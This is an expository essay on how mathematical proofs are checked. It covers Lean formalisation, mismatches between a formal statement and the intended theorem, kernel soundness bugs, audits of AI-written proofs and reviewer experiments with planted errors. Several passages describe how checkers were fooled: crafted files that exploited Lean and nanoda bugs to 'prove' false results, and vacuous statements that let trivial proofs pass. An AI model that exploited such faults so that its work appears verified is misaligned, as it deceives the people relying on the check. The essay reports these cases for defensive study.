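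The oldest of these errors came to light during Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Crystalline cohomology, which number theorists use heavily, relies on the divided power algebra, a 1965 construction by Norbert Roby in which expressions such as $T^n/n!$ make sense even where division by $n!$ is impossible. Antoine Chambert-Loir found that a lemma behind the theory was wrong. The abstract of Buzzard's 2025 talk, *Formalizing Fermat*, lists holes in "some old mathematics" among the project's unexpected consequences. The construction itself still holds. In *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, Chambert-Loir (2025) describes the parts he has formalised and explains how to complete the rest.

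### Large proofs that held up

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 74%, of space. The proof combined hundreds of pages of mathematics with long computer calculations. Twelve referees spent years checking it and told the *Annals of Mathematics* that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

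Hales started the Flyspeck project to formalise his whole proof of the Kepler conjecture, including the calculations. His team finished in 2014. They found errors in the original proof, but none that invalidated it. The formalisation confirmed the referees' verdict with a certainty they couldn't provide.

Peter Scholze, one of the critics of Mochizuki's proof, had "some small lingering doubts" about a theorem of his own and asked for a formal check. A summary from Lean (2026) reports that a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof "with only minor corrections". The team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. So people can check an argument one step at a time without understanding the whole, at least when a proof assistant keeps track of what each step depends on.

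According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days, largely on its own; humans occasionally commented on priorities and wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The theorem was the last unformalised one on Freek Wiedijk's 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges, according to Xena, so formalisers have now confirmed all 100.

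### How many of the errors were fatal?

The Higgs error made a paper's main theorem false, but the theorems survived the errors that Tao, Gouëzel and Chambert-Loir found. A percentage based on so few cases would mean little, particularly because selection biases it in both directions.

Formalisers mostly choose famous theorems, which many people have studied and often proved in several ways. Wiedijk's 100 theorems are among the least likely in mathematics to be false, so their clean record is weak evidence about ordinary papers. But a fatal error gets its own article, while a formaliser who repairs a small slip may only leave a note in the code. Formalisers who get stuck may give up without learning whether the problem was in their own work or in the published proof.

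Tooby-Smith points out that his was one of the first research-level physics papers that anyone tried to formalise, and that nobody chose it in the hope of finding an error. He takes this as a worrying hint that many other papers contain errors, but the evidence is weak. For example, if his paper had been one of the first five and the other four were sound, the true share of papers with such an error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

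The check that found 7 of 50 *Annals* theorems false as printed is more systematic. It suggests that literally false statements are common even in the best journals, but that most of them are easy to repair. The check covered only theorem statements, so it can't show how many proofs were wrong. Measuring that would require formalising a random sample of refereed papers in full. If an AI system can formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, such a study may soon be practical.

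### What a person still has to read

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that the authors claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the formal proof valid?

Computers can answer the last three. The first needs somebody who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

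Buzzard, for example, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. This slip is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement had required $a$ to be less than 0, no natural number would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof even though the statement covered no cases.

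A subtler slip appears in Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, recount. Hales shows that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius $r$ is at most

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}}+\frac{c}{r}$$

but his $c$ can depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has one $c$ for all packings. This is the same confusion as in the Higgs paper. It does less harm here, because $c/r$ shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so the limiting density of each packing is still at most 74%. But only the intended version gives a limit for a ball of a given size before anyone has seen the packing.

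Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can completely take over the job of checking that a formal statement matches the informal question. A program would need a formal version of the question to compare against, and a person would then have to check that version. AI systems can still catch many slips. In the Fermat project, Claude agents checked one another's statements. Most of those were intermediate lemmas, where a misstatement could waste effort but couldn't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks every use of a lemma. Only the final statement and the definitions it relies on have to mean what people think they mean.

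#### OpenAI's August release

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science with complete Lean proofs. It put the statements in separate files so that people could read them without the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured the files:

| | Proofs | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | 20.6 MB | 55.6 KB |
| Share of the released Lean code | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The proofs are 379 times as large as the statements. But the statement files contain 218 custom definitions, often where Mathlib's would have worked. A reader who trusts Mathlib still has to compare each of these with its standard meaning. OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system reviewed it.

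One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups and the algebras built from them. Its statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 local definitions. Within a day, a critique appeared arguing that the groups in the counterexample don't meet a condition of the conjecture. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, other readers pointed out an apparent mistake in its group theory, and some people asked language models who was right. Kallel and El Louadi reported that the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later and that, as far as the public record showed, no specialist had read the 223 lines and given a verdict.

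They class this as the most laborious kind of dispute, because they think reading the statement can't settle it. That seems too pessimistic, since by their own account the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. Lean accepted the proof, so the groups in it meet that condition even if a critic doubts the intermediate lemmas. A specialist would only have to confirm the definitions, which could take days but doesn't require reading the proof.

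### How often the statement is the problem

OpenAI released a much larger collection in October 2026, with 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so Lean hadn't checked it. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code did state it. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

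After Buzzard's post, the website Artificial Wasteland used his questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. *The Footprint Moved*, its account of the audit, reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. This is one small site's audit of itself, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

These figures include only mismatches that somebody noticed, so they don't show how often an expert would miss an error when reading a formal statement carefully. Measuring that would require statements with planted errors.

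Much depends on how many new definitions the reader has to check. Buzzard gives two recent examples:

- A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take over 50 hours.
- Axiom Math has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to its statement, and they would take 28 hours to read. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

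Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. If the definitions had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. This reasoning can't rule out the opposite mistake, because a definition that accidentally included too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

### Faults in the kernel

The kernel is also a program and can contain errors. The most serious are soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few such bugs in Lean for many years, and that discoveries spiked briefly in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them.

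*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the best-known example. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a patched version the same day.

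Users who don't trust a proof's author can run the proof through a second checker that other programmers wrote independently. The main one, nanoda, checked the part that Lean's kernel missed. But a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's file exploited both that bug and the one in Lean's kernel. Two checkers with different faults are much safer than one, but someone who knows both faults can write a false proof that passes both checkers.

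Lean's release notes for 22 July, those for 28 July, for 10 August and for 14 September 2026 list the soundness bugs that the developers fixed:

| Release | Bugs fixed | Who found them | What protected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The recommended procedure for untrusted proofs |
| 28 July | 1 | Ramana Kumar | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | 3 more | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with AI | nanoda |
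| 14 September | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda for two, but it accepted a false proof based on the third |

All these bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they are very unlikely to have affected ordinary proofs. They matter more when the author has a reason to cheat. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

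The security company Trail of Bits found a fault outside Lean's kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that when a user asked for one byte at an impossibly large position, Lean's definition gave an empty text while the compiled program returned the whole text. The company used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A careful user would have noticed, because Lean listed an extra assumption among the theorem's dependencies, that the compiled program was right. The developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and completed the repair within five days.

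These repairs were fast because each report came with a short file that anyone could run. Finding the faults took much longer. The text-cutting bug was in every stable version of Lean released before Trail of Bits found it.

Breitner responded to the spike by writing con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

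### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need more than 40 years of full-time work to read it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, based on Buzzard's four questions.

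The part that needed human judgement takes up two lines, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints in full. In ordinary notation, they state that for every complex number $s$ with $\zeta(s)=0$,

$$s \neq 1 \ \text{ and } \ s\neq -2(n+1) \text{ for all } n\in\mathbb{N} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

A reader has to check details such as where the natural numbers start. In Lean they start at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians know that the zeta function is zero. With $n+2$ in place of $n+1$, the statement wouldn't exclude −2, so it would be false. The first condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

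The two lines also depend on a definition of the zeta function. Both the definition and the statement come from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Alpöge therefore didn't need to write his own statement, and nobody had to wonder whether he had adjusted it to suit the proof.

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, a 61.6 GB file. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's exactly. The proof checker Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. The export contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checkers.

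A few runs ended without a verdict. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker declined the file because they didn't support one type of definition in it. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Someone had to look into each of these cases, but no checker had rejected a step in any of them.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took 17 hours. Later that month, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) said that mathematicians hadn't finished reviewing the 166-page report, and that part of the work was to check that the Lean statement matched the claim. The famous Navier–Stokes problem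 has several versions, some with an outside force and some without, so a reader has to check which one the formal statement describes.

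## Audits of proofs written by AI

When a proof has a Lean version, people need to read only the Lean statement and definitions. More than half of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 had no Lean code, so somebody had to read the arguments. During 2026 mathematicians publicly checked many long, fluent proofs by AI systems and recorded their verdicts and changes of mind. These records show how experts check a proof when they can't use the author's reputation or hesitant writing to decide where to look.

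### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research questions whose answers they had kept private. Most were lemmas, small results needed for a larger project, and each had a human proof of about five pages or less (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Anyone could try them with any AI system. The mathematicians released their solutions eight days later.

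The organisers didn't grade the submissions. People posted proofs and discussed them online, and their informal agreement was the closest thing to a verdict. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organisers' own trials with public models had produced confident proofs for every problem, but only two were correct.

Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, released solutions to six of the ten First Proof problems. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that a majority of assessors accepted all six. Such counts depend on the rule for split panels. *RMA* (2026), which also recruited mathematicians to judge First Proof solutions, counted a solution as correct only if every assigned expert accepted it, and called a split panel inconclusive.

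OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. It had taken expert feedback on some of them and, for some problems, had people choose the best of several attempts. Its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of those. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published on 20 February, lists only five such proofs. The company had thought that its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

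### How the experts found the flaws

In their commentary, the organisers discuss their own trials with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini, and in three cases they show how an expert found the flawed step.

Paul Nelson's problem 2 is to determine whether a single function can do a certain job for every member of a large family. Some AI attempts chose a different function for each member, which is much easier and already known to work. The false Higgs theorem rested on the same confusion. ChatGPT's best attempt avoided this mistake and reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral isn't zero. The next step was supposed to make the quantity inside the integral constant, so that the integral clearly couldn't be zero. Nelson knew that this quantity usually varies in the simplest case, and concluded that the plan couldn't work. He found the faulty line by looking for the first statement that was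 stronger than what is generally true, which was an existence result that ChatGPT had called "standard".

Shmuel Weinberger refuted a lemma in the proofs for problem 7 with a one-line counterexample. The lemma connects a map's fixed points, which are the points it doesn't move, with a quantity called the Lefschetz number. In his counterexample, sliding the whole number line along moves every point, but the Lefschetz number, as those proofs define it, is −1 rather than 0. He also pointed out that a known construction satisfies every condition the proofs used but not their conclusion, so no proof of that kind can work.

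Mohammed Abouzaid's problem 8 is about smoothing a surface made of flat faces without breaking a geometric condition. He knew the AI proofs had a gap before he found it, because they put the surface into a standard position near each corner and edge with no discussion of whether those choices were compatible. After a careful reading, he traced the error in one proof to a step that assumes the regions around the edges needn't overlap the regions around the corners. They must overlap, because every edge ends at a corner. A reader with no training in the field can judge that step in a minute. Abouzaid thinks the proof can be repaired, but only with a lot of calculation.

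All three experts had already solved the problem, so they knew where the difficulty was and which shortcuts couldn't work. A referee reading a proof of a new theorem doesn't have this advantage.

A checker that objects to a sound step can also miss a real flaw. One of Aletheia's proofs for problem 7 contains a fatal error that Sun describes as highly concealed. An AI checker without guidance is likely to object that the proof doesn't say its group is linear, as in Sun's earlier example. It would then be right to reject the proof, but for the wrong reason. To test whether a checker could find the real error, Sun cut the text down to the flawed part and added the missing condition.

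### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The organisers ran a stricter test in June, with ten new problems and four AI systems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how 30 experts judged 39 proofs of up to 12 pages each. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. The editors then gave each proof one of four verdicts:

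| Verdict | Proofs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 | Any complaints are about style |
| Minor revisions | 12 | Any errors are easy to correct |
| Major revisions | 3 | A serious flaw, but the approach may work |
| Reject | 19 | No clear way to save the proof |

At least one system produced a proof in the top two categories for seven of the ten problems, but no system did so for more than six.

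The referees met for two days. If all of them worked eight hours a day, they spent a combined total of about 12 hours on each proof, or about five hours per referee. That is a lot of time for a 12-page proof by the standards of journal refereeing.

The referees also agreed with each other much more than Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians did about the integral of $1/x$. The editors' summaries mention no proof that one referee would have passed and another rejected. The largest disagreement was over a proof for problem 8, which some referees wanted to reject and others wanted to send back for major revisions.

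The refereeing rules probably helped. Referees could not rate a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however badly written it was. If they were unsure whether an error was minor or major, they asked themselves whether they would need to see the correction. Referees could ask one another mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

At least five of the 19 rejections did not require anyone to find a flaw, because the AI system had written that its solution was incomplete.

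In at least seven others, a crucial step relied on a source that didn't support it. One proof for problem 4 quoted a theorem almost identical to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper, which contains no such statement. Anyone with a copy can confirm this without understanding the mathematics. A proof for problem 5 cited a real result but claimed that a property holds everywhere, when the result establishes this only "almost everywhere", which allows for exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error, but all three referees rejected the proof.

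Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the AI systems often wrote out routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes citing "standard arguments". This suits referees, who check the hardest steps first. The June results therefore provide little evidence of how well referees would find an error in a routine passage.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a later round in which thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Separate scores make it easier to tell whether a referee found a mathematical error or disliked the presentation.

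### An objection to a formula that wasn't there

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) audited OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 by reviewing 18 assessments of individual chapters, each on one topic. It found no confirmed error in a principal result that had survived further checking.

This evidence is limited because Lean had already accepted formal proofs of the ten principal results, so the reviewers were unlikely to find a false one. The assessments also vary in depth. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Three chapters had only one assessment each. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project and wrote some of the material, so they weren't independent of it.

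The most informative episode was a mistake by the reviewers. Chapter 6 is about quantum games that players play many times in parallel. An early audit, to which Sienicki and Sienicki contributed, announced that a condition in one lemma was the wrong way round. The condition in the paper is

$$\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D}\Pr\left[\,\overline{W_i}\mid W_D\right]>\delta$$

Here $n$ is the number of games, $D$ is a subset of the games, $W_i$ means that the players win game $i$, and $W_D$ means they win every game in $D$. The bar over $W_i$ means "not". In words, if the players have won all the games in $D$, their chance of losing a remaining game, averaged over those games, is more than $\delta$.

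The reviewers had worked from text that software extracted from the PDF, and the software had dropped the bar. Without the bar, the condition is about the chance of winning instead of losing. Suppose the players have a 90% chance of winning each remaining game and $\delta$ is 0.2. Their chance of losing is 10%, so they meet the altered condition but not the real one.

The difference matters because the lemma is part of a greedy argument, which builds up a set such as $D$ one step at a time. If the average chance of losing is more than $\delta$, at least one remaining game has a chance of losing above $\delta$. Adding that game to $D$ cuts the chance of winning every game in $D$ by more than a fraction $\delta$. This reasoning fails with the altered condition, because players who always win would meet that condition, and adding games would never reduce their chance of winning them all.

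The auditors had objected to an altered formula that wasn't in the paper. The objection was reasonable for that formula, and a reviewer could have supported it with a counterexample. The auditors withdrew it after they looked at the typeset page, and their revised audit of 25 August records no confirmed error in the argument.

In the earlier cases, a counterexample was the easiest kind of objection to judge. In this case, one would have misled a judge who saw only the quoted formula, because it did refute the formula as quoted. Comparing the quotation with the original page would have taken about a minute. AI reviewers that read the same extracted text could all make the same mistake, so their agreement would add little evidence.

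#### A chapter that one reviewer couldn't fully check

Chapter 8 proves an inequality that settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the volume of convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major revisions because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check independently. Neither confirmed an error, and the more critical reviewer offered no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki class the chapter as "verification incomplete" rather than averaging the two recommendations. The reviewers disagree about whether the written proof justifies its steps in enough detail.

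#### Checking a result without reading its proof

Later papers supported some of the conclusions by other methods. The closest vector problem asks for the point of a grid nearest to a given point. Chapter 7 shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of $n^{1/400}$ of the best distance. A paper by Song raises this factor to almost $n^{1/8}$. For $n$ equal to a million, the factor goes from about 1.04 to about 5.6. Any algorithm that gets within a factor of 1.04 also gets within 5.6, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's as long as the two papers define the problem in the same way.

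Zhou also disproved the Connes conjecture, whose formal statement was the subject of the August dispute, by constructing two groups. Zhou worked independently of OpenAI but had help from one of its public models. The conjecture would still be false if OpenAI's written argument had a flaw, but Zhou's result doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family.

### The October manuscripts

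OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, covering 372 problems. Liu reports that an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same work. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. The changes ranged from repairing proofs to fixing an outdated citation, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

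Together these make up 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, and the withdrawn ones make up 0.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day.

A closer check of a few papers found many more mistakes. Liu describes how OSVerify, the AI checker that Nie and colleagues built, examined eleven of OpenAI's preprints on central problems. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. Liu also reports two cases in which OSVerify checked other people's or his own AI-assisted work. The outcomes differ a great deal:

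| Work | What checkers found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 OpenAI manuscripts | One sign error that affected all three | Withdrawn |
| 14 OpenAI manuscripts | Problems with proofs, statements, assumptions or a citation | Revised |
| 11 OpenAI preprints | A nontrivial mistake in each | Main conclusions survived revision |
| Draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture | One error that affected three places | OSVerify suggested fixes |
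| Draft proof of a conjecture by Kamnitzer | A major error | Repaired, but the new version had another error that broke the proof |

If a debate judge rejected any argument in which the opponent found a real mistake, he would reject the arguments for the main conclusions of all eleven preprints, even though every conclusion survived. If he instead assumed that mistakes can be repaired, he would have accepted the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew.

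The sample is small, and Liu has an interest in the result because he counts OSVerify among his group's systems. Even if the eleven preprints had been a random sample, finding no fatal errors in them would be compatible with up to 28% of such papers having one.

#### Twelve checks that missed the same error

The Manin constant conjecture, about a number associated with elliptic curves, had been open for more than 55 years. Liu and two co-authors obtained an AI-assisted proof and put an early draft through twelve rounds of AI checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra. These rounds found no errors, but OSVerify then found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

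If each round had an independent 20% chance of catching the error, at least one of the twelve would have caught it 93% of the time. The rounds probably all missed it for the same reason. OSVerify may have succeeded because it searched differently, breaking the proof into parts and examining candidate errors separately. One case can't establish that, particularly one that Liu chose to report because OSVerify did well.

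OSVerify found a major error in the proof of Kamnitzer's conjecture. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error. As with the stable Adams conjecture, the correction needed as much checking as the original.

### How many objections were wrong

Most of these audits report errors that experts confirmed, but not how many mistaken objections the experts had to dismiss first. Liu, for example, gives no such count for the eleven preprints. A study of much easier mathematics provides a better count.

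Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, three times over. An AI judge compared the 1,395 proofs with the standard human ones and flagged 29 as wrong. Two human experts reviewed all 29 and confirmed 26 of the errors. The other three were false alarms:

| Run | Flagged by the AI judge | Confirmed by experts |
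|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 26 |

The AI judge wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of the sound proofs, so about 90% of its objections were right even though fewer than 2% of the proofs were wrong. If it had flagged 5% of the sound proofs, it would have raised about 68 false alarms, and only 28% of its objections would have been right.

The experts checked only a sample of the proofs that the judge had passed, so the study can't show how many errors both missed. Euclid's theorems are also well known, and the judge had a correct proof of each to compare with, which someone checking a new theorem would not have. When the researchers asked Claude to try the affected propositions again, it produced valid proofs.

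For research-level proofs, the figures are much less precise. One of the 18 assessments in the August audit led to a withdrawn claim of error, a rate of about 6%. With so few assessments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 27%. Liu reports results for OSVerify on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 35 of them valid. Using a deliberately weak model, the checker caught 58% of the invalid solutions when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. But 5% of 35 is less than two, so the limit allowed only one false rejection.

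Expert referees also raise mistaken doubts. In the June round of First Proof, a referee found a step unclear in a proof for problem 2. On further analysis, the step turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. The referees had time to settle the doubt, so it did no lasting harm.

### Are machine-written proofs harder to check?

The June referees complained about readability, and Scientific American wrote that the round required "heroic interventions to sift sense from slop". None of the proofs for problems 2 and 7 included a diagram, although mathematicians in those fields expect them. One proof did not say which method of calculation it used, and another described results from recent papers as "standard". One referee found no technical fault in a proof for problem 6 but thought it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

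Li and colleagues measured some of these differences in their study of Euclid. The standard English translation averages 314 words per proof, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 568, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 702 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 375. About 40% of the AI systems' citations were to definitions and other basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The AI systems tended to rebuild an argument from the beginning where Euclid would cite an earlier theorem.

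Working from definitions instead of citing theorems makes a proof longer, but it could make a single step easier to judge. To check a step that uses only a definition, a reader doesn't need to know what an earlier theorem says or whether its conditions hold. A detailed AI proof may therefore be worse for a referee who reads all of it but better for a judge who reads one line. The judge loses this advantage when the disputed line is one of the hard steps that AI systems tend not to explain.

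Some AI proofs were also easy to read. A referee of another proof for problem 6 said checking any claim took no more than "a bit of looking back in the text". The editors thought one proof for problem 1 had perhaps slightly better exposition than a typical human solution.

None of these audits had referees check human and AI proofs of the same theorems without knowing which were which, so they can't measure the difference in how hard the two are to check. Published human proofs also have an advantage, because their authors have usually revised them for readers, while the June proofs came straight from the AI systems.

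An episode from May 2026 suggests how much revision can help. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi recount that five mathematicians, including Noga Alon and W. T. Gowers, posted a short, human-checked version on the day of the announcement and connected its main ideas to existing work. Other mathematicians accepted the result within weeks. But readers of the short version check the mathematicians' argument, so they would not find an error in the original that the mathematicians had repaired or left out.

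## Experiments with planted errors: how much reviewers find unaided

In experiments with planted errors, researchers know what there was to find, so they can count the errors that every reviewer missed, which wasn't possible in the audits of AI-written proofs.

None of the experiments described here planted an error in a long research proof. The closest used the short argument about primes, and all 20 mathematicians who read it found the false step. Larger experiments used medical papers, web software and short AI-written arguments, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a referee would do with 50 pages of mathematics.

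### Medical papers with eight or nine errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish and inserted eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 returned reports. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. Smith (1997) reports in *Peer review* that nobody spotted more than five and 16% spotted none. Some reviewers didn't know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports, but neither condition changed how many weaknesses they found.

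Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial at the same journal. They took three published papers about randomised trials, which assign participants to forms of care by chance, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part and had three weeks for each paper. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on appraising trials, another received a self-study package, and a control group had no training. The table shows the average number of major errors that each group found.

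| Paper | No training | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before training | About 2.6 | About 2.6 | About 2.6 |
| Second, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find more errors in the second paper. By the third, the difference between trained and untrained reviewers was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. Even the best group missed more than five of the nine major errors. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

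*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance had influenced who went into which group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers did particularly badly on errors about the context of the study.

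#### One error instead of nine

On the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers correctly recommended rejection, although they found less than a quarter of the major errors. A paper with nine errors gives a reviewer nine chances to notice that something is wrong. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each error, the average on the first paper, and the chances are independent, the reviewer will find at least one of the nine 95% of the time. If the paper has only one error, the reviewer will find it 29% of the time.

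A proof with one flawed step is like a paper with a single error. Comparing it to papers with several planted errors may be slightly unfair to the reviewers, since Schroter and colleagues suspect that some of them stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. They might have kept looking if there had been only one error to find.

#### Which reviewers find more

Reviewers also differed in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing, reports that reviewers of one of the papers found an average of 2.58 major errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Callaham found a similar spread among reviewers of a fictitious manuscript. Those whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those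 rated poorly.

These differences are hard to predict from a reviewer's CV. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the background factors they tested, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict better reviews. An editor who wants a reviewer good at finding errors therefore does better to look at past reviews than at CVs.

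### Thirty developers and seven vulnerabilities

Experience didn't predict success with code either. A Berkeley dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a content management system, the kind of program people use to edit a website. It was a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types:

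- Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser.
- Cross-site request forgery tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a command the user didn't intend.
- SQL injection lets an attacker's text run as a database command.

All three are well-known types of flaw, and a single line can cause one. For SQL injection, that line might paste whatever a visitor types straight into a database command.

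None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence of poor reviewing than it sounds, because a reviewer with a 70% chance of finding each vulnerability independently would find all seven only 8% of the time. In a group of 30 such reviewers, there is about an 8% chance that nobody would find all seven. But the dissertation also reports that overall effectiveness was low and varied a lot between reviewers. Neither education nor experience explained the variation.

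Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have needed less evidence before reporting a problem. If so, a client who picks the reviewers with the most real findings will also get more false alarms.

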